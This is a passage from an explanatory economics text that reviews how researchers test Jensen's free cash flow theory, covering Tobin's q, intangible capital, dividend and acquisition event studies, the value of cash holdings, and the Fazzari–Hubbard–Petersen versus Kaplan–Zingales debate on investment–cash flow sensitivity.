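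Ewens, Peters and Wang (2025), in *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*, replaced these conventions with estimates of how fast research loses its value and how much administrative spending creates a lasting asset. They inferred both from prices in firm exits, such as acquisitions, where a buyer values the whole firm, including the knowledge and organisation that its accounts leave out. They applied the results to firms from 1978 to 2017.

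Their stocks of intangible capital are 15% smaller on average than those from the usual assumptions, vary more between industries, and explain firms' market values better. In the worked example, a 15% cut takes intangible capital from 200 to 170 and raises total q from 1.0 to 1.1. The change is small for most purposes, but it moves the firm from the threshold to clearly above it.

Using acquisition prices to estimate intangible capital can bias this test. In Jensen's account, managers overpay for other companies, and an inflated price makes the target's intangible capital look larger than it is. The estimates would then be somewhat too high, and firms' total q too low. Exit prices are still better evidence than a fixed 30%, because someone actually paid them.

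### Market power and mispricing

A high standard q can have several causes besides good prospects. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating how far firms set prices above costs. An apparent gap between price and cost may come from market power, unmeasured intangible capital, or a cost of capital set too low. Total q corrects only for intangible capital, and only as accurately as that capital is estimated.

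Market power is a particular problem for tests of Jensen's theory because it can raise a firm's average q even when further investment would destroy value. A broadcaster whose licence keeps rivals out might earn 30 a year on capital of 100. At a 10% cost of capital, it is worth 300 and has a q of 3. If it doubled its capital, it would have to sell the extra advertising time at low prices, and its profit would rise only to 36. The second 100 would add only 60 in value. Jensen expected free cash flow to cause the most trouble where competition is weak, and those are the firms whose average q is most inflated. A test that looks for overinvestment only where q is low will tend to leave them out.

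Evidence on older companies supports the same conclusion. According to Song and Wee, Lee, Shin and Stulz found in 2021 that large firms with a higher q do not invest more but buy back more shares. Lee, Shin and Stulz concluded that q at such firms measures the returns on past investment, not the prospects of new projects. A large firm with a high q and generous buybacks may be doing what shareholders want. If it keeps its profits instead, q alone does not show whether it should.

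Petersen and colleagues noted in their 1988 study of financing constraints that comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of market power if the firm's markup of price over cost stays constant. This comparison works in a regression that tests whether investment rises when q does, but it can't show whether a q of 1.4 is high or low because it discards the level of q.

Share prices can also be wrong. If the shares in the worked example were overvalued by 25%, their true value would be 256 instead of 320, and total q would be 0.79 instead of 1.0. Jensen raised concerns about this kind of overvalued company in 2005.

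Cummins, Hassett and Oliner valued firms from financial analysts' earnings forecasts instead of share prices. Song and Wee built a similar measure and found that it had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.79 with the market-based one. It was also consistently higher, which fits earlier findings that analysts are too optimistic. Using forecasts in place of prices would therefore make fewer firms look short of profitable projects, perhaps only because the forecasts are too high.

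*The Role of Intangible Investment in Predicting Stock Returns* (2025) gives more support for relying on market prices. It tests whether intangible investment helps predict stock returns in 1963–1992 and 1993–2022, and concludes that investors price this investment correctly regardless of how it is accounted for. If so, the numerator of q is reliable for research-heavy firms even though their balance sheets are not. But prices that are right on average can still be badly wrong for one firm in one year, and correct prices do not fix errors in the denominator.

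### Why investment now follows q more closely

For decades, q explained investment so poorly that many economists considered the theory a failure, but the fit has since improved. Andrei, Mann and Moyen (2018), in *Learning and the improving relationship between investment and q*, compared total American business investment with the q of the whole corporate sector. They found that q explained only 8% of the variation in the investment rate from 1975 to 1995, but nearly 70% from 1995 to 2015. For year-on-year changes, the share rose from under 1% to over 48%.

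The result is surprising because intangible capital, which the standard measure omits, grew over the same years. Andrei and colleagues attribute the result to larger swings in q. Investment also depends on many other things, which obscure the effect of q when q varies little. Suppose q explains half the variation in investment. If the swings in q become three times as wide and nothing else changes, q contributes nine times as much variance and explains 90% of the total.

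The data on individual firms fit this account. The standard deviation of q across firms rose from less than 5 in the 1980s and 1990s to over 10 in the 2000s. Andrei and colleagues sorted firms into four groups by how much each firm's q varied over time. Investment followed q most closely in the most volatile group and showed no particular relation to it in the least volatile group.

Andrei and colleagues attribute the volatility to learning. A firm that does a lot of research keeps finding out whether its prospects are better or worse than it thought, which changes both its value and its investment plans. If so, q should track investment best in industries where it depends least on current cash flow, and they found that it does. A rival explanation is that the theory has always worked for firms with a lot of intangible capital and that such firms have become more common. Peters and Taylor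 found that total q explains 47% of the variation in total investment among the most intangible-heavy quarter of firms and 23% among the least. They could not explain the difference, but learning may explain it, and Andrei and colleagues found the better fit in high-tech industries even before the aggregate relation improved.

The improvement doesn't help much with Jensen's firms. The value of a stable, cash-rich business probably changes little from year to year, and investment is least related to q in such firms.

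A closer fit between investment and q does not make any fixed level of q a better threshold. Andrei and colleagues studied whether investment and q move together, not whether their levels match. Gutiérrez and Philippon found in 2016 that aggregate investment had drifted down while q drifted up, and they attributed this to weaker competition and weaker corporate governance. If q rises for reasons unrelated to new projects, a threshold of 1 flags fewer firms each decade and misses some it would once have flagged.

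### Where to draw the line

A project with a marginal q of 1 is worth exactly what it costs, which makes 1 the natural threshold. Personal taxes can lower it. In the tax model that Petersen and colleagues use, shareholders pay one rate on dividends and a lower one on capital gains. With a 40% tax on dividends, a dollar paid out leaves them 60 cents. If the firm keeps the dollar and invests it in something worth 75 cents, their shares rise by 75 cents, and after a 20% tax on the gain they also have 60 cents. They are equally well off, so the threshold for retained profit is

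**q = (1 − dividend tax) / (1 − capital gains tax) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75**

A project with a q of 0.8 has a negative net present value, yet shareholders who face these taxes prefer it to a dividend. In this model, a mature firm that follows its shareholders' wishes invests until marginal q falls to 0.75. If the firm also meets Hayashi's conditions, its average q is 0.75 too, and a test with a threshold of 1 would classify it as overinvesting.

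A project funded by new shares has a higher threshold, a q of at least 1, because shareholders who put in fresh money have no dividend tax to avoid. The threshold rises further if investors cannot tell the firm from worse ones, the problem Myers and Majluf described. Suppose a firm's true q is 1.5 but the market values it at 1.2. Selling shares at that price gives away part of the existing business, so the new project has to be worth at least 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, times its cost to make up for the loss. This firm would fund a project with a q of 1.1 from its own profit but would not issue shares for it.

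The threshold of 0.75 depends on tax rates and on how firms pay shareholders. Since 2003 the United States has taxed most dividends at the same rates as long-term capital gains, so the remaining advantage of gains is that shareholders can defer the tax until they sell. If the dividend rate is 20% and deferral cuts the effective rate on gains to 10%, the threshold is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. For pension funds and other investors who pay neither tax, it is 1. It is also about 1 when the firm pays out cash through buybacks, because shareholders then pay capital gains tax whether the firm invests the money or pays it out. Because firms now pay out so much through buybacks, the case for a threshold well below 1 is weaker than it was in 1988.

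The choice of threshold changes which firms a test covers. In Petersen and colleagues' sample for 1970 to 1984, the median q of the 334 mature manufacturers with the highest dividends was 1.0, so a threshold of 1 would have classified about half of those firms' observations as low-q.

Total q cannot exceed standard q for a firm with a positive market value, because it divides the same number by more capital. A firm below 0.75 on standard q is therefore also below it on total q, however its research and brands are valued. The remaining doubts are whether its shares are undervalued, its old plant lowers its average q, or its physical capital is overstated. The evidence that a firm has low q is much weaker if it scores 1.5 on standard q and 0.7 on total q, because the classification depends on the estimate of intangibles. Averaging q over several years reduces the effect of temporary swings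 in the share price, including those that come with a boom.

Researchers can also rank firms by q within their industry instead of choosing a fixed threshold. This removes errors that all the firms share, such as a wrong industry-wide depreciation rate. Ranking fails when the whole industry overinvests, as the oil companies did after 1973. About half of them would still rank above the median q, so the test would classify them as having enough good projects.

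## Testing how the market values cash kept by low-q firms

Sorting firms by q identifies those that may lack good projects, but it doesn't show what they do with their cash. Share prices can help show this, because Jensen's theory predicts that a wasteful firm's shares will rise on news of a larger payout and fall on news of heavier spending.

The valuation formula shows how large the reaction could be. If the 6% firm that keeps half its profit announces that it will keep only 40% from now on, its value rises from 429 to 474, or 11%. The same announcement lowers the value of the 15% firm from 3,000 to 2,250.

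Those figures assume that investors expect the change to last. If they think the 6% firm will go back to keeping half after a year, they expect it to pay out 6 more this year. Each dollar it keeps adds 43 cents to its value, so shareholders gain 57 cents on each extra dollar paid out, and the share price rises by 0.7%. A small price reaction can therefore mean either that the firm wastes little or that investors don't expect the higher payout to last.

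### Dividend announcements

Share prices tend to rise when firms raise their dividends. For a long time, the usual explanation was that managers raise dividends to signal that they expect higher profits. In 1989 Larry Lang and Robert Litzenberger used q to separate this explanation from Jensen's. Good news about profits should matter whatever a firm's q, but if a higher dividend also keeps money away from wasteful managers, the price should move more at low-q firms. They found that prices did respond more to dividend changes at low-q firms, which looked likely to overinvest.

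However, sorting firms by q also sorts them by dividend yield, the yearly dividend as a percentage of the share price. Of the example firms that keep half their profit, the 6% firm yields 7% and the 15% firm yields 2.5%. People who want income from their shares, or who pay little tax on dividends, tend to own high-yield firms, and they may welcome a higher dividend even if the firm wastes no cash. Economists call this the clientele explanation.

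David Denis, Diane Denis and Atulya Sarin compared the three explanations in 1994, using both share prices and what firms did after the announcement, and found little support for overinvestment. If a higher dividend takes money away from managers who would have wasted it, low-q firms should invest less after raising the dividend. Instead, firms with a q below 1 raised their capital spending after dividend increases and reduced it after cuts. Analysts also revised their earnings forecasts after dividend changes, as signalling predicts. In 1995, Pyung Sig Yoon and Laura Starks likewise found that capital spending rose over the three years after a dividend increase and fell after a cut.

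These results weaken the case for Jensen's theory less than they seem to. Suppose a low-q firm's cash flow rises by 30, and it raises its dividend by 10 and its capital spending by 20. The firm invests more after raising its dividend, but it might have raised investment by 30 if it had kept the dividend unchanged. To rule out Jensen's explanation, a researcher would have to know how much the firm would have invested without the dividend increase.

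Later research makes the larger reaction at low-q firms harder to interpret. Kaplan and Perez Cavazos (2019), in *Investment as the Opportunity Cost of Dividend Signaling*, found that dividends are more informative about earnings at firms with weak investment opportunities, and that dividend changes are more informative when opportunities are poor across the economy. If so, signalling alone could make share prices respond more at low-q firms, and Lang and Litzenberger's comparison no longer separates the two theories.

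In *Signaling Safety*, Rossi, Weber and Michaely found that after a firm changes its dividend, the variability of its cash flow changes, but the level does not change as signalling models predict. Investors may therefore take a higher dividend as a sign that profits have become safer, which would raise the share price even at a firm that wastes no cash.

Two further tests looked at payouts that should matter more than a routine dividend increase. Ryan, Besley and Lee (2000), in *An Empirical Analysis of Reactions to Dividend Policy Changes for NASDAQ Firms*, studied firms that started or stopped paying dividends and found strong support for signalling but only limited support for the free cash flow theory. However, NASDAQ firms were often young and growing, so few would have fitted Jensen's description. Howe, He and Kao (1992) studied special dividends and large one-off buybacks, which take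 a lot of cash from managers at once. Their results suggested that firms mostly use these payouts to signal that their shares are undervalued.

The dividend evidence supports Jensen only weakly. Investors do react more to dividends at low-q firms, but there are at least three possible reasons for this, and signalling more easily explains what the firms did afterwards.

### Bids for other companies

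An acquisition is a better event to study because the firm is spending the cash instead of paying it out. Lang, Walkling and Stulz examined successful tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from another company's shareholders at a stated price. They compared the bidder's stock return around the offer with its cash flow, separately for bidders with high and low q.

Among low-q bidders, those with more cash flow had significantly lower returns. High-q bidders showed no such relation, and the difference between the two groups was also significant. The result held for several measures of cash flow and after controlling for features of the bidder and the contest.

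Signalling does not easily explain this pattern. A large cash flow is normally good news, and a firm that can pay for a purchase from its own profits avoids the cost of raising money. It is hard to see why ample cash should make a bid look worse, and only at low-q firms, unless investors think the cash lets managers overpay or buy the wrong company. Jarrad Harford's 1999 research on American companies also supports this explanation. Companies with large cash reserves were more likely to make bids, and their shares tended to do badly when they announced a bid.

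The loss on a deal can also be larger than the fall in the share price. Suppose a low-q firm holds 50 in cash, which investors value at only 20 because they expect managers to waste most of it. The firm then spends the 50 on a company worth 30. It loses 20 on the purchase, but its market value rises by 10 because investors had expected worse. The test is therefore less likely to find overinvestment where investors already expect it. This makes a fall in the share prices of cash-rich, low-q bidders stronger evidence of overinvestment.

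A bid can also lower the share price for a reason unrelated to waste. Investors may infer from it that the bidder has run out of projects in its own business, or that its managers are more pessimistic about that business than investors had realized, even if the purchase itself is a sensible use of the money. The announcement return combines this inference with investors' judgment of the purchase, and the controls can remove only the differences between bidders that researchers can measure.

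### The value of an extra dollar of cash

Dividend changes and bids happen on particular days, but firms add to or spend their cash all year. In *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, Faulkender and Wang (2006) therefore used share returns over a whole year to estimate how much investors value an extra dollar held by a firm. Suppose a firm's shares are worth 1,000 at the start of the year and its cash rises by 50 during the year. If its shares return 3 percentage points more than those of similar firms that year, and nothing else about the firm has changed, investors have valued the extra 50 at 30, or 60 cents on the dollar.

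Other things always do change, so the method uses a regression across many firms and years:

**R − R\* = γ₀ + γ₁(ΔC/M) + γ₂(C/M)(ΔC/M) + γ₃L(ΔC/M) + controls**

R is the firm's share return over the year, and R\* is the return on a portfolio of firms with a similar size and ratio of book to market value. M is the market value of the firm's shares at the start of the year, C is its cash at that point, and ΔC is the change in cash during the year. L is debt as a share of debt plus the market value of equity. The controls include changes in earnings, other assets, research spending, interest and dividends, along with any new money the firm raised. Because a share return is also a change in value divided by M, the coefficients convert directly into dollars:

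**Value of one more dollar of cash = γ₁ + γ₂(C/M) + γ₃L**

Faulkender and Wang estimated that an extra dollar of cash was worth $0.94 to shareholders of the average firm. The value was lower for firms that already held a lot of cash, had more debt or could raise money easily. Debt lowers the value because part of each extra dollar makes lenders safer instead of enriching shareholders.

The market can value a dollar of retained cash at less than a dollar even if the firm wastes none of it, because the taxes behind the 0.89 threshold for q also make a dollar eventually paid out as a dividend worth only 89 cents to shareholders who pay those taxes.

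Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, asked whether the value of a firm's cash depends on how well outsiders can control its managers. They estimated that a dollar of cash in a poorly governed firm is worth only $0.42 to $0.88, and that good governance approximately doubles this value. Their 2005 draft, which explains the calculation in detail and gives slightly different figures, covers 1,958 listed American firms from 1990 to 2003, excluding financial companies and utilities.

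The draft measures governance by counting a firm's takeover defences and by adding up the stakes of institutions that own more than 5% of its shares. For each measure, it compares the best-governed third of firms with the worst-governed third and drops the middle third.

| Measure of governance | Value of a dollar, poorly governed firms | Value of a dollar, well-governed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover defences | $0.38 | $1.54 |
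| Large institutional shareholders | $0.87 | $1.23 |

Taxes could explain the 87 cents, especially because the United States taxed dividends more heavily for most of those years than it does now. But they cannot easily explain the 38 cents, or the gap between the two columns, since shareholders of well-governed firms pay taxes too.

The high values are also a problem. If a dollar inside the average well-governed firm were worth $1.54, the firm could sell a dollar's worth of new shares and immediately make its owners 54 cents richer. A small company that investors know little about might be unable to do that, but the median firm in the sample had sales of about $1 billion, and roughly half the firms had rated bonds. The estimates also vary with the sample. The regression that gave Faulkender and Wang $0.94 gives $1.29 for the firms in the draft, which are fewer, larger and more recent.

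Two flaws in the method could produce errors of this kind. A firm's cash often rises because business has gone well, and the controls may not capture all of the good news. If a new contract brings in 10 this year and raises the value of the firm's future profits by 4, the regression may attribute the whole 14 to the cash and value each dollar at $1.40. Investors may also have foreseen the increase. If they expected 6 of the 10, the total value of the shares rises by only 4, and each dollar of cash appears to be worth 40 cents instead of a dollar.

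Cash that investors already expect is a particular concern in tests of Jensen's theory, because the stable, mature businesses he described have predictable cash flows. If such firms also have more takeover defences, the regression would underestimate the value of their cash even if their managers spent it well. *The Marginal Value of Cash*, a more recent paper in Management Science, argues that existing methods lack a rigorous theoretical foundation and often give implausibly high or low estimates. It instead estimates the value of cash from a model of how firms choose their savings when outside funding is costly and managers' interests differ from shareholders'.

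Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's stronger evidence comes from how quickly firms used up excess cash, not from these dollar values. They estimated how much cash each firm would normally hold, given features such as its size, cash flow and growth prospects, and called anything above that excess cash. Over five years, the median firm with strong takeover defences used up more than half of its excess cash, while firms with few defences kept most of theirs.

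They also compared the profitability of firms that were running down their excess cash. Among firms with few large institutional shareholders, holding excess cash equal to 10% of sales at the start of the year was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points lower. Among firms with many, the difference was about 0.2 points. Overinvestment should produce this pattern, and the evidence comes from the accounts, so it doesn't depend on investors having judged the firm correctly. But accounting returns can also fall because a new plant takes several years to reach full production.

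The comparison sorts firms by governance rather than by q, so the poorly governed group includes firms with plenty of good projects. Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011) called the evidence inconclusive on whether poor governance is linked to larger cash holdings or to a lower value for firms that hold a lot of cash. Some studies find that poorly governed firms hold less cash because they spend it faster, often on acquisitions, so a small cash balance does not show that a firm has used its profits well.

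### Share returns after heavy investment

Announcement tests assume that investors recognise a bad investment as soon as they hear about it. Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, tested whether investors are instead slow to notice. They found that firms that substantially raised capital spending had lower share returns in the following years than comparable firms. The effect was stronger at firms with high cash flow and low debt, where managers have the most freedom to spend.

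Suppose a firm spends 50 on a plant worth 30. If investors understand this at once, the firm's market value falls by 20 on the day of the news, and its shares earn a normal return from then on. If investors are slow, the value might fall by 5 that day and by another 15 over the next few years, as the plant's disappointing profits come in. An announcement test would measure only the loss of 5, and a study of later returns would measure the 15. Titman and colleagues concluded that investors underreact to signs of empire building. If they are right, announcement tests understate overinvestment, and q is too high at the firms that have just spent the most.

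The lower returns may instead reflect a lower cost of capital. Consider a project that costs 75 and pays 6 a year forever. It is worth 60 if shareholders require a 10% return, and about 86 if they require 7%. A firm whose cost of capital falls from 10% to 7% should therefore go ahead with the project, and its shares will then return 7% a year, the rate investors now require. A researcher who still expected 10% would find that the shares underperformed by 3 percentage points a year, although the firm had wasted nothing.

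Titman and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that the link between heavy investment and poor returns was significant only in periods when hostile takeovers were less common. Jensen's theory predicts this, whereas there is no obvious reason for a change in the cost of capital to stop mattering when takeovers are common. But hostile bids in the United States were concentrated in the 1980s, so the comparison depends heavily on one decade, in which interest rates and tax law also changed.

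Investors may also have been too optimistic about these firms from the start. Firms that raise capital spending tend to have had high share returns beforehand and often issue new shares. Other researchers had already shown that shares tend to do poorly after a long run of high returns or a new issue. Titman and colleagues found that the effect of investment was independent of both.

### What each test needs

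All these tests need a market price for the firm's shares, which rules out private companies and subsidiaries wholly owned by another company. Their other requirements differ:

| Test | What it needs | What else could give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a dividend change | A change that investors did not expect | News about profits or risk; shareholders who want income |
| Reaction to a bid | A known date on which investors learned of the bid | Bad news about the bidder's existing business |
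| Value of an extra dollar of cash | Yearly prices and accounts for many firms | Changes in cash that investors foresaw |
| Returns after heavy investment | Several years of prices and a benchmark for normal returns | A fall in the cost of capital; shares that were overpriced |

The tests also work on groups of firms, because a single share price is too noisy. If a share typically moves by 2% on an ordinary day, a rise of 0.7% after a dividend announcement could easily be chance. Across 400 independent announcements, the typical error in the average falls to about 0.1%, so an average rise of 0.7% is very unlikely to be chance. A significant average shows that low-q firms tend to waste cash, though any one of them may not.

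The return tests cannot detect steady waste that investors expect. The 6% firm that always keeps half its profit has a 7% dividend yield and grows by 3% a year, so its shareholders earn 10%, the normal return for its risk. They earn this every year unless the firm changes its payout ratio or surprises them with its spending. The price already reflected the loss from its poor projects when today's shareholders bought their shares, so the loss appears only in the level of q.

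## Estimating investment–cash flow sensitivity: Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen against Kaplan and Zingales

The 6% firm's steady waste doesn't show in its share returns but may show in its investment–cash flow sensitivity. If the firm invests half of any profit in new projects, whatever their returns, its coefficient on cash flow should be about 0.5.

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, who made the cash-flow coefficient popular, used it to look for the opposite of overinvestment. In 1988 they asked whether some firms miss good projects because they lack cash, and they read a high coefficient as a sign of too little money. In 1997 Kaplan and Zingales re-examined the firms with the highest coefficients and found that most had money to spare. Their paper is titled *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, and they answer "No" in the abstract. Researchers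 looking for overinvestment run the same regression, so the dispute affects how they can interpret a high coefficient.

### Own cash, then debt, then new shares

A firm can pay for a project from its own profit, by borrowing, or by selling new shares. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen argued that for many firms the cost rises in that order, which they called a financing hierarchy. Profit is cheapest because keeping it saves shareholders the tax on a dividend, and the firm doesn't have to convince outsiders that the project is good. Debt costs more as it builds up, since bankruptcy becomes more likely and lenders attach conditions, such as limits on further borrowing. New shares cost the most when investors can't tell good firms from bad ones. Fees widen the gap for small firms. In the early 1970s, they took about 14% of the money raised by share issues under $1 million, against 4% for issues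 over $100 million.

The effect on investment depends on how many good projects a firm has. In the earlier example, a project needed a q of 0.75 if the firm paid for it from profit and 1.25 if it had to sell undervalued shares. Suppose a firm has a cash flow of 60 and could spend 100 on projects with a q of 1.1, but cannot borrow. It invests 60 and pays no dividend. If its cash flow rises to 70, it invests 70, so its coefficient on cash flow is 1. Another firm has the same cash flow but could spend only 40 on such projects. It invests 40 and pays out the rest whether its cash flow is 60 or 70, so its coefficient is zero. A firm whose projects have a q of 2 would also have a coefficient of zero, because it would sell shares to cover whatever its own cash didn't.

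If the first firm could borrow at a rising cost, its coefficient would fall between zero and 1. The more steeply the cost of debt rises, the less the firm can borrow to make up for a bad year.

Dividends give an outsider a clue to which kind of firm this is. A firm short of cheap funds has no reason to pay a dividend, whereas a firm that pays a large one could cut it before giving up a good project.

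### The regression and its results

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen studied 422 American manufacturers with records from 1970 to 1984 in the database of Value Line, an investment research company. Their low-payout group was the 49 firms that had paid less than 10% of their profit in dividends in at least ten of the fifteen years. Another 39 firms had paid between 10% and 20% in at least ten years, and the remaining 334 formed the high-payout group. A firm may pay no dividend because it has no profit, so they excluded firms whose sales had shrunk after inflation.

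They then estimated this equation separately for each group:

**I/K = firm effect + year effect + β × q + γ × (CF/K) + error**

I is the year's spending on plant and equipment, K is the firm's capital at the start of the year, and CF is its cash flow, which is roughly profit with depreciation added back. The firm effect removes each firm's average, so the regression compares a firm's good years with its bad years rather than one firm with another. The year effect removes anything that hit all firms at once, such as a recession. The coefficient γ is the sensitivity that remains after removing these effects.

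| Group | Firms | Share of profit kept | Average q | γ, 1970–84 | γ, 1970–75 | β, 1970–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payout | 49 | 94% | 3.8 | 0.461 | 0.670 | 0.0008 |
| Middle | 39 | 83% | 2.4 | 0.363 | 0.349 | 0.0046 |
| High payout | 334 | 58% | 1.6 | 0.230 | 0.254 | 0.0020 |

In an average year, a low-payout firm had a cash flow of 30% of its capital and invested 26%. If its cash flow rose to 40%, a coefficient of 0.461 implies that it would invest about 31%. Cash flow typically swung by 20% of capital at a low-payout firm and 6% at a high-payout one, which would move investment by about 9% and 1.4% of capital.

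The coefficients on q are tiny, with investment rising by only 0.2% of capital at the high-payout firms and 0.08% at the low-payout firms when q rose by 1. If q is so weakly related to investment, it may also be a poor control for a firm's prospects, and the cash flow coefficient could then partly reflect prospects that q doesn't measure.

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen were aware of this, so they based their argument on the gap between groups. The hierarchy predicts a coefficient near zero for the 334 high-payout firms, which could cut dividends, but the regression gave 0.230. They attributed this mainly to the weakness of average q. Adding sales to the regression lowered the coefficient to 0.086, and they doubted that managers wasting spare cash could explain the whole effect. They reasoned that whatever q misses should distort every group's coefficient in much the same way, so the extra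 0.231 for low-payout firms should reflect the cost of outside money. With sales included, the gap was still 0.200.

Several other findings fit their reading. The low-payout firms issued new shares in 28% of years, and their q was 1.6 higher in those years than in others, as one would expect if they waited for projects good enough to justify expensive financing. The difference was only 0.2 at the high-payout firms. Debt did not make up for poor profits, since 43 of the 49 low-payout firms tended to borrow more when earnings were high. The low-payout firms also invested more in years that they began with more cash, and the high-payout firms did not. This result is useful because last year's cash balance is a weaker indicator of a firm's prospects than this year's profit.

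The gap was also largest early on, when outsiders knew least about these firms. Value Line added companies once investors took an interest in them and then collected their earlier accounts. By 1980 it had not yet added 29 of the 49 low-payout firms. As Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen extended the sample year by year from 1970–75 to 1970–84, the low-payout coefficient fell steadily from 0.670 to 0.461. The drawback of this sample is that a firm that was small in 1970 and failed by 1980 never entered the database, so the 49 are companies whose projects mostly turned out well.

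### What the firms' own reports said

None of this showed directly that the 49 firms lacked money, so Kaplan and Zingales read each firm's annual report or regulatory filing for every year, along with its accounts and an index of news stories. From 1977 American regulators required firms to discuss whether they had enough cash for their plans, which made the later reports more detailed. Kaplan and Zingales sorted 719 firm-years (one firm in one year) into five groups. Firms in the first group plainly had more money than they needed, while those in the last had broken the terms of their loans or cut investment for lack of cash.

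| Status in the year | Share of firm-years | Median earnings ÷ interest | Median cash and unused credit, % of capital | Years in which lenders barred dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not constrained | 54.5% | 8.0 | 73% | 6% |
| Likely not constrained | 30.9% | 5.9 | 42% | 28% |
| Possibly constrained | 7.3% | 4.2 | 34% | 46% |
| Likely constrained | 4.8% | 2.8 | 21% | 69% |
| Constrained | 2.6% | 1.1 | 23% | 79% |

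Kaplan and Zingales found no evidence that a shortage of money had limited investment in the two groups they rated least financially constrained, which make up 85% of firm-years. The median firm in the least constrained group ended the year with enough cash and unused credit to pay for that year's investment almost two more times.

The accounts support the ranking, since firms further down the table were weaker on almost every measure. The investment data support it too. With q held fixed, firms invested less in the year after a worse status, by 17% of capital after a "likely constrained" year and 25% after a "constrained" one. A real shortage of finance should reduce investment in this way, so the categories seem to capture a real shortage.

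Kaplan and Zingales then grouped the firms by their whole history and ran the 1988 regression again:

| Firm's record over 1970–84 | Firms | Coefficient on cash flow | Same, without years of sales growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never constrained | 19 | 0.702 | 0.531 |
| Possibly constrained at some time | 8 | 0.180 | 0.104 |
| Likely constrained at some time | 22 | 0.340 | 0.233 |
| All | 49 | 0.395 | 0.246 |

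The firms that never lacked money had the highest coefficient by far. (The figure for all 49 firms differs from the 0.461 of 1988 mostly because Kaplan and Zingales measured q differently.) Their best example is Hewlett-Packard, which told shareholders in its 1982 annual report that relying on its own funds had never limited its growth and that its cash had grown substantially. Its coefficient over the fifteen years was 1.15, so its investment rose by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of cash flow.

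The last column of the table weakens the 1988 result in another way. The regression divides investment and cash flow by capital at the start of the year, so rapid growth during the year raises both ratios together, even at a firm that can borrow as much as it likes. Suppose a firm normally has cash flow of 30 and invests 26 for every 100 of capital, and a surge in demand raises both by half within the year. Investment rises by 13 and cash flow by 15, which gives a coefficient of 0.87. Without the years of fastest growth, the coefficient for the 49 firms falls to about 0.25, close to the 0.230 of the high-payout group. Much of the original gap therefore came from a few exceptional years.

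But a young firm needs the most money in those years, so a shortage of finance would probably show up there if anywhere, and dropping them could hide it. The comparison is also uneven, because the 0.230 estimate comes from the full set of years. Kaplan and Zingales argue that this matters little, since mature firms rarely grow so fast.

Kaplan and Zingales discuss a possible flaw in their own result. A firm that never invests more than it earns will have a high coefficient on cash flow and will seldom get into difficulty. A firm that borrows to invest ahead of its earnings will have a low coefficient and may well run short later. Sorting firms by their whole history would then give the pattern in the table whether or not a lack of finance affects the coefficient.

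To deal with this, they sorted by the previous year's status alone. The coefficient was about 0.41 after a year without constraint, 0.17 after a "possibly constrained" year and close to zero after the two worst. They also sorted firms once, by their status in a single year, and followed them for the next seven. The unconstrained firms had the higher coefficient in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in five. These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a cautious firm was probably cautious the year before too.

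### Why the coefficient need not rise with the constraint

The 1988 method assumes that the worse a firm's access to outside money, the more closely its investment follows its cash. Kaplan and Zingales tested that assumption with a model of a single period. A firm has W in cash of its own and raises E from outside, so it can invest I = W + E. The investment returns F(I), and each further dollar returns less than the one before. Outside money carries an extra cost C(E, k), where k stands for how badly placed the firm is to raise it. The firm chooses its investment to maximise

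**F(I) − C(E, k) − I, with I = W + E**

The firm invests until the return on the last dollar equals that dollar plus the extra cost of raising it, or F₁(I) = 1 + C₁(I − W, k). The subscript 1 marks the effect of one more dollar. F₁₁, which is negative, is the rate at which the return on the last dollar changes as investment grows, and C₁₁ is the rate at which the cost of the next outside dollar rises as the firm raises more outside money.

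Now give the firm one more dollar of its own, and let investment rise by dI/dW. The return on the last dollar changes by F₁₁ × dI/dW. Outside money changes by dI/dW − 1, so its marginal cost changes by C₁₁ × (dI/dW − 1). The two sides must stay equal, which gives

**dI/dW = C₁₁ / (C₁₁ − F₁₁)**

If outside money carries no extra cost, C₁₁ is zero and so is the sensitivity. If the cost rises with the amount raised, the sensitivity lies between 0 and 1. A positive coefficient therefore indicates a constraint in this model. But a larger coefficient may not indicate a tighter constraint, because the sensitivity also depends on F₁₁, which may differ between a firm that invests a little and one that invests a lot.

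Suppose F(I) = 20√I, so that the last dollar returns 10/√I and the firm would invest 100 if money were no problem. Let the next outside dollar cost an extra 5 cents for every dollar already raised. (This is much steeper than real firms face, to make the effect easy to see.)

| Firm | Own cash | Investment | Raised outside | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5 | 25 | 20 | 0.56 |
| Better off | 59 | 64 | 5 | 0.84 |
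| Almost self-sufficient | 99 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Rich | 100 or more | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The poor firm has given up three-quarters of its good projects, and its investment is the least sensitive to cash flow of the three firms that need outside money. It invests so little that the return on its last dollar falls steeply as it expands, so it soon stops investing extra cash and uses the rest to replace expensive outside money. At the better-off firm, returns fall more gently, and most of an extra dollar goes into new projects. Sensitivity rises as the constraint eases, then drops to zero when the constraint disappears.

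How general this is depends on the shapes of the two curves. Differentiating the sensitivity with respect to W gives

**d²I/dW² = (F₁₁₁C₁₁² − C₁₁₁F₁₁²) / (C₁₁ − F₁₁)³**

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on how quickly each curve bends. In the example, the cost rises at a constant rate, so C₁₁₁ is zero, and returns flatten out as investment grows, so F₁₁₁ is positive. Sensitivity therefore rises with cash. If the return on the last dollar fell in a straight line, F₁₁₁ would also be zero, and the three firms that need outside money would have the same sensitivity. Economic theory gives no reason to assume a straight line, and many ordinary production functions behave like the one in the example.

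The model also assumes that outside money becomes more expensive as a firm raises more. Kaplan and Zingales admit that this may be wrong, because issue costs per dollar fall with the size of the issue. If C₁₁ were negative, the formula would give a negative sensitivity, meaning that a firm would invest less when it had more cash. Neither side found that in the data.

### The replies from 1996 to 2000

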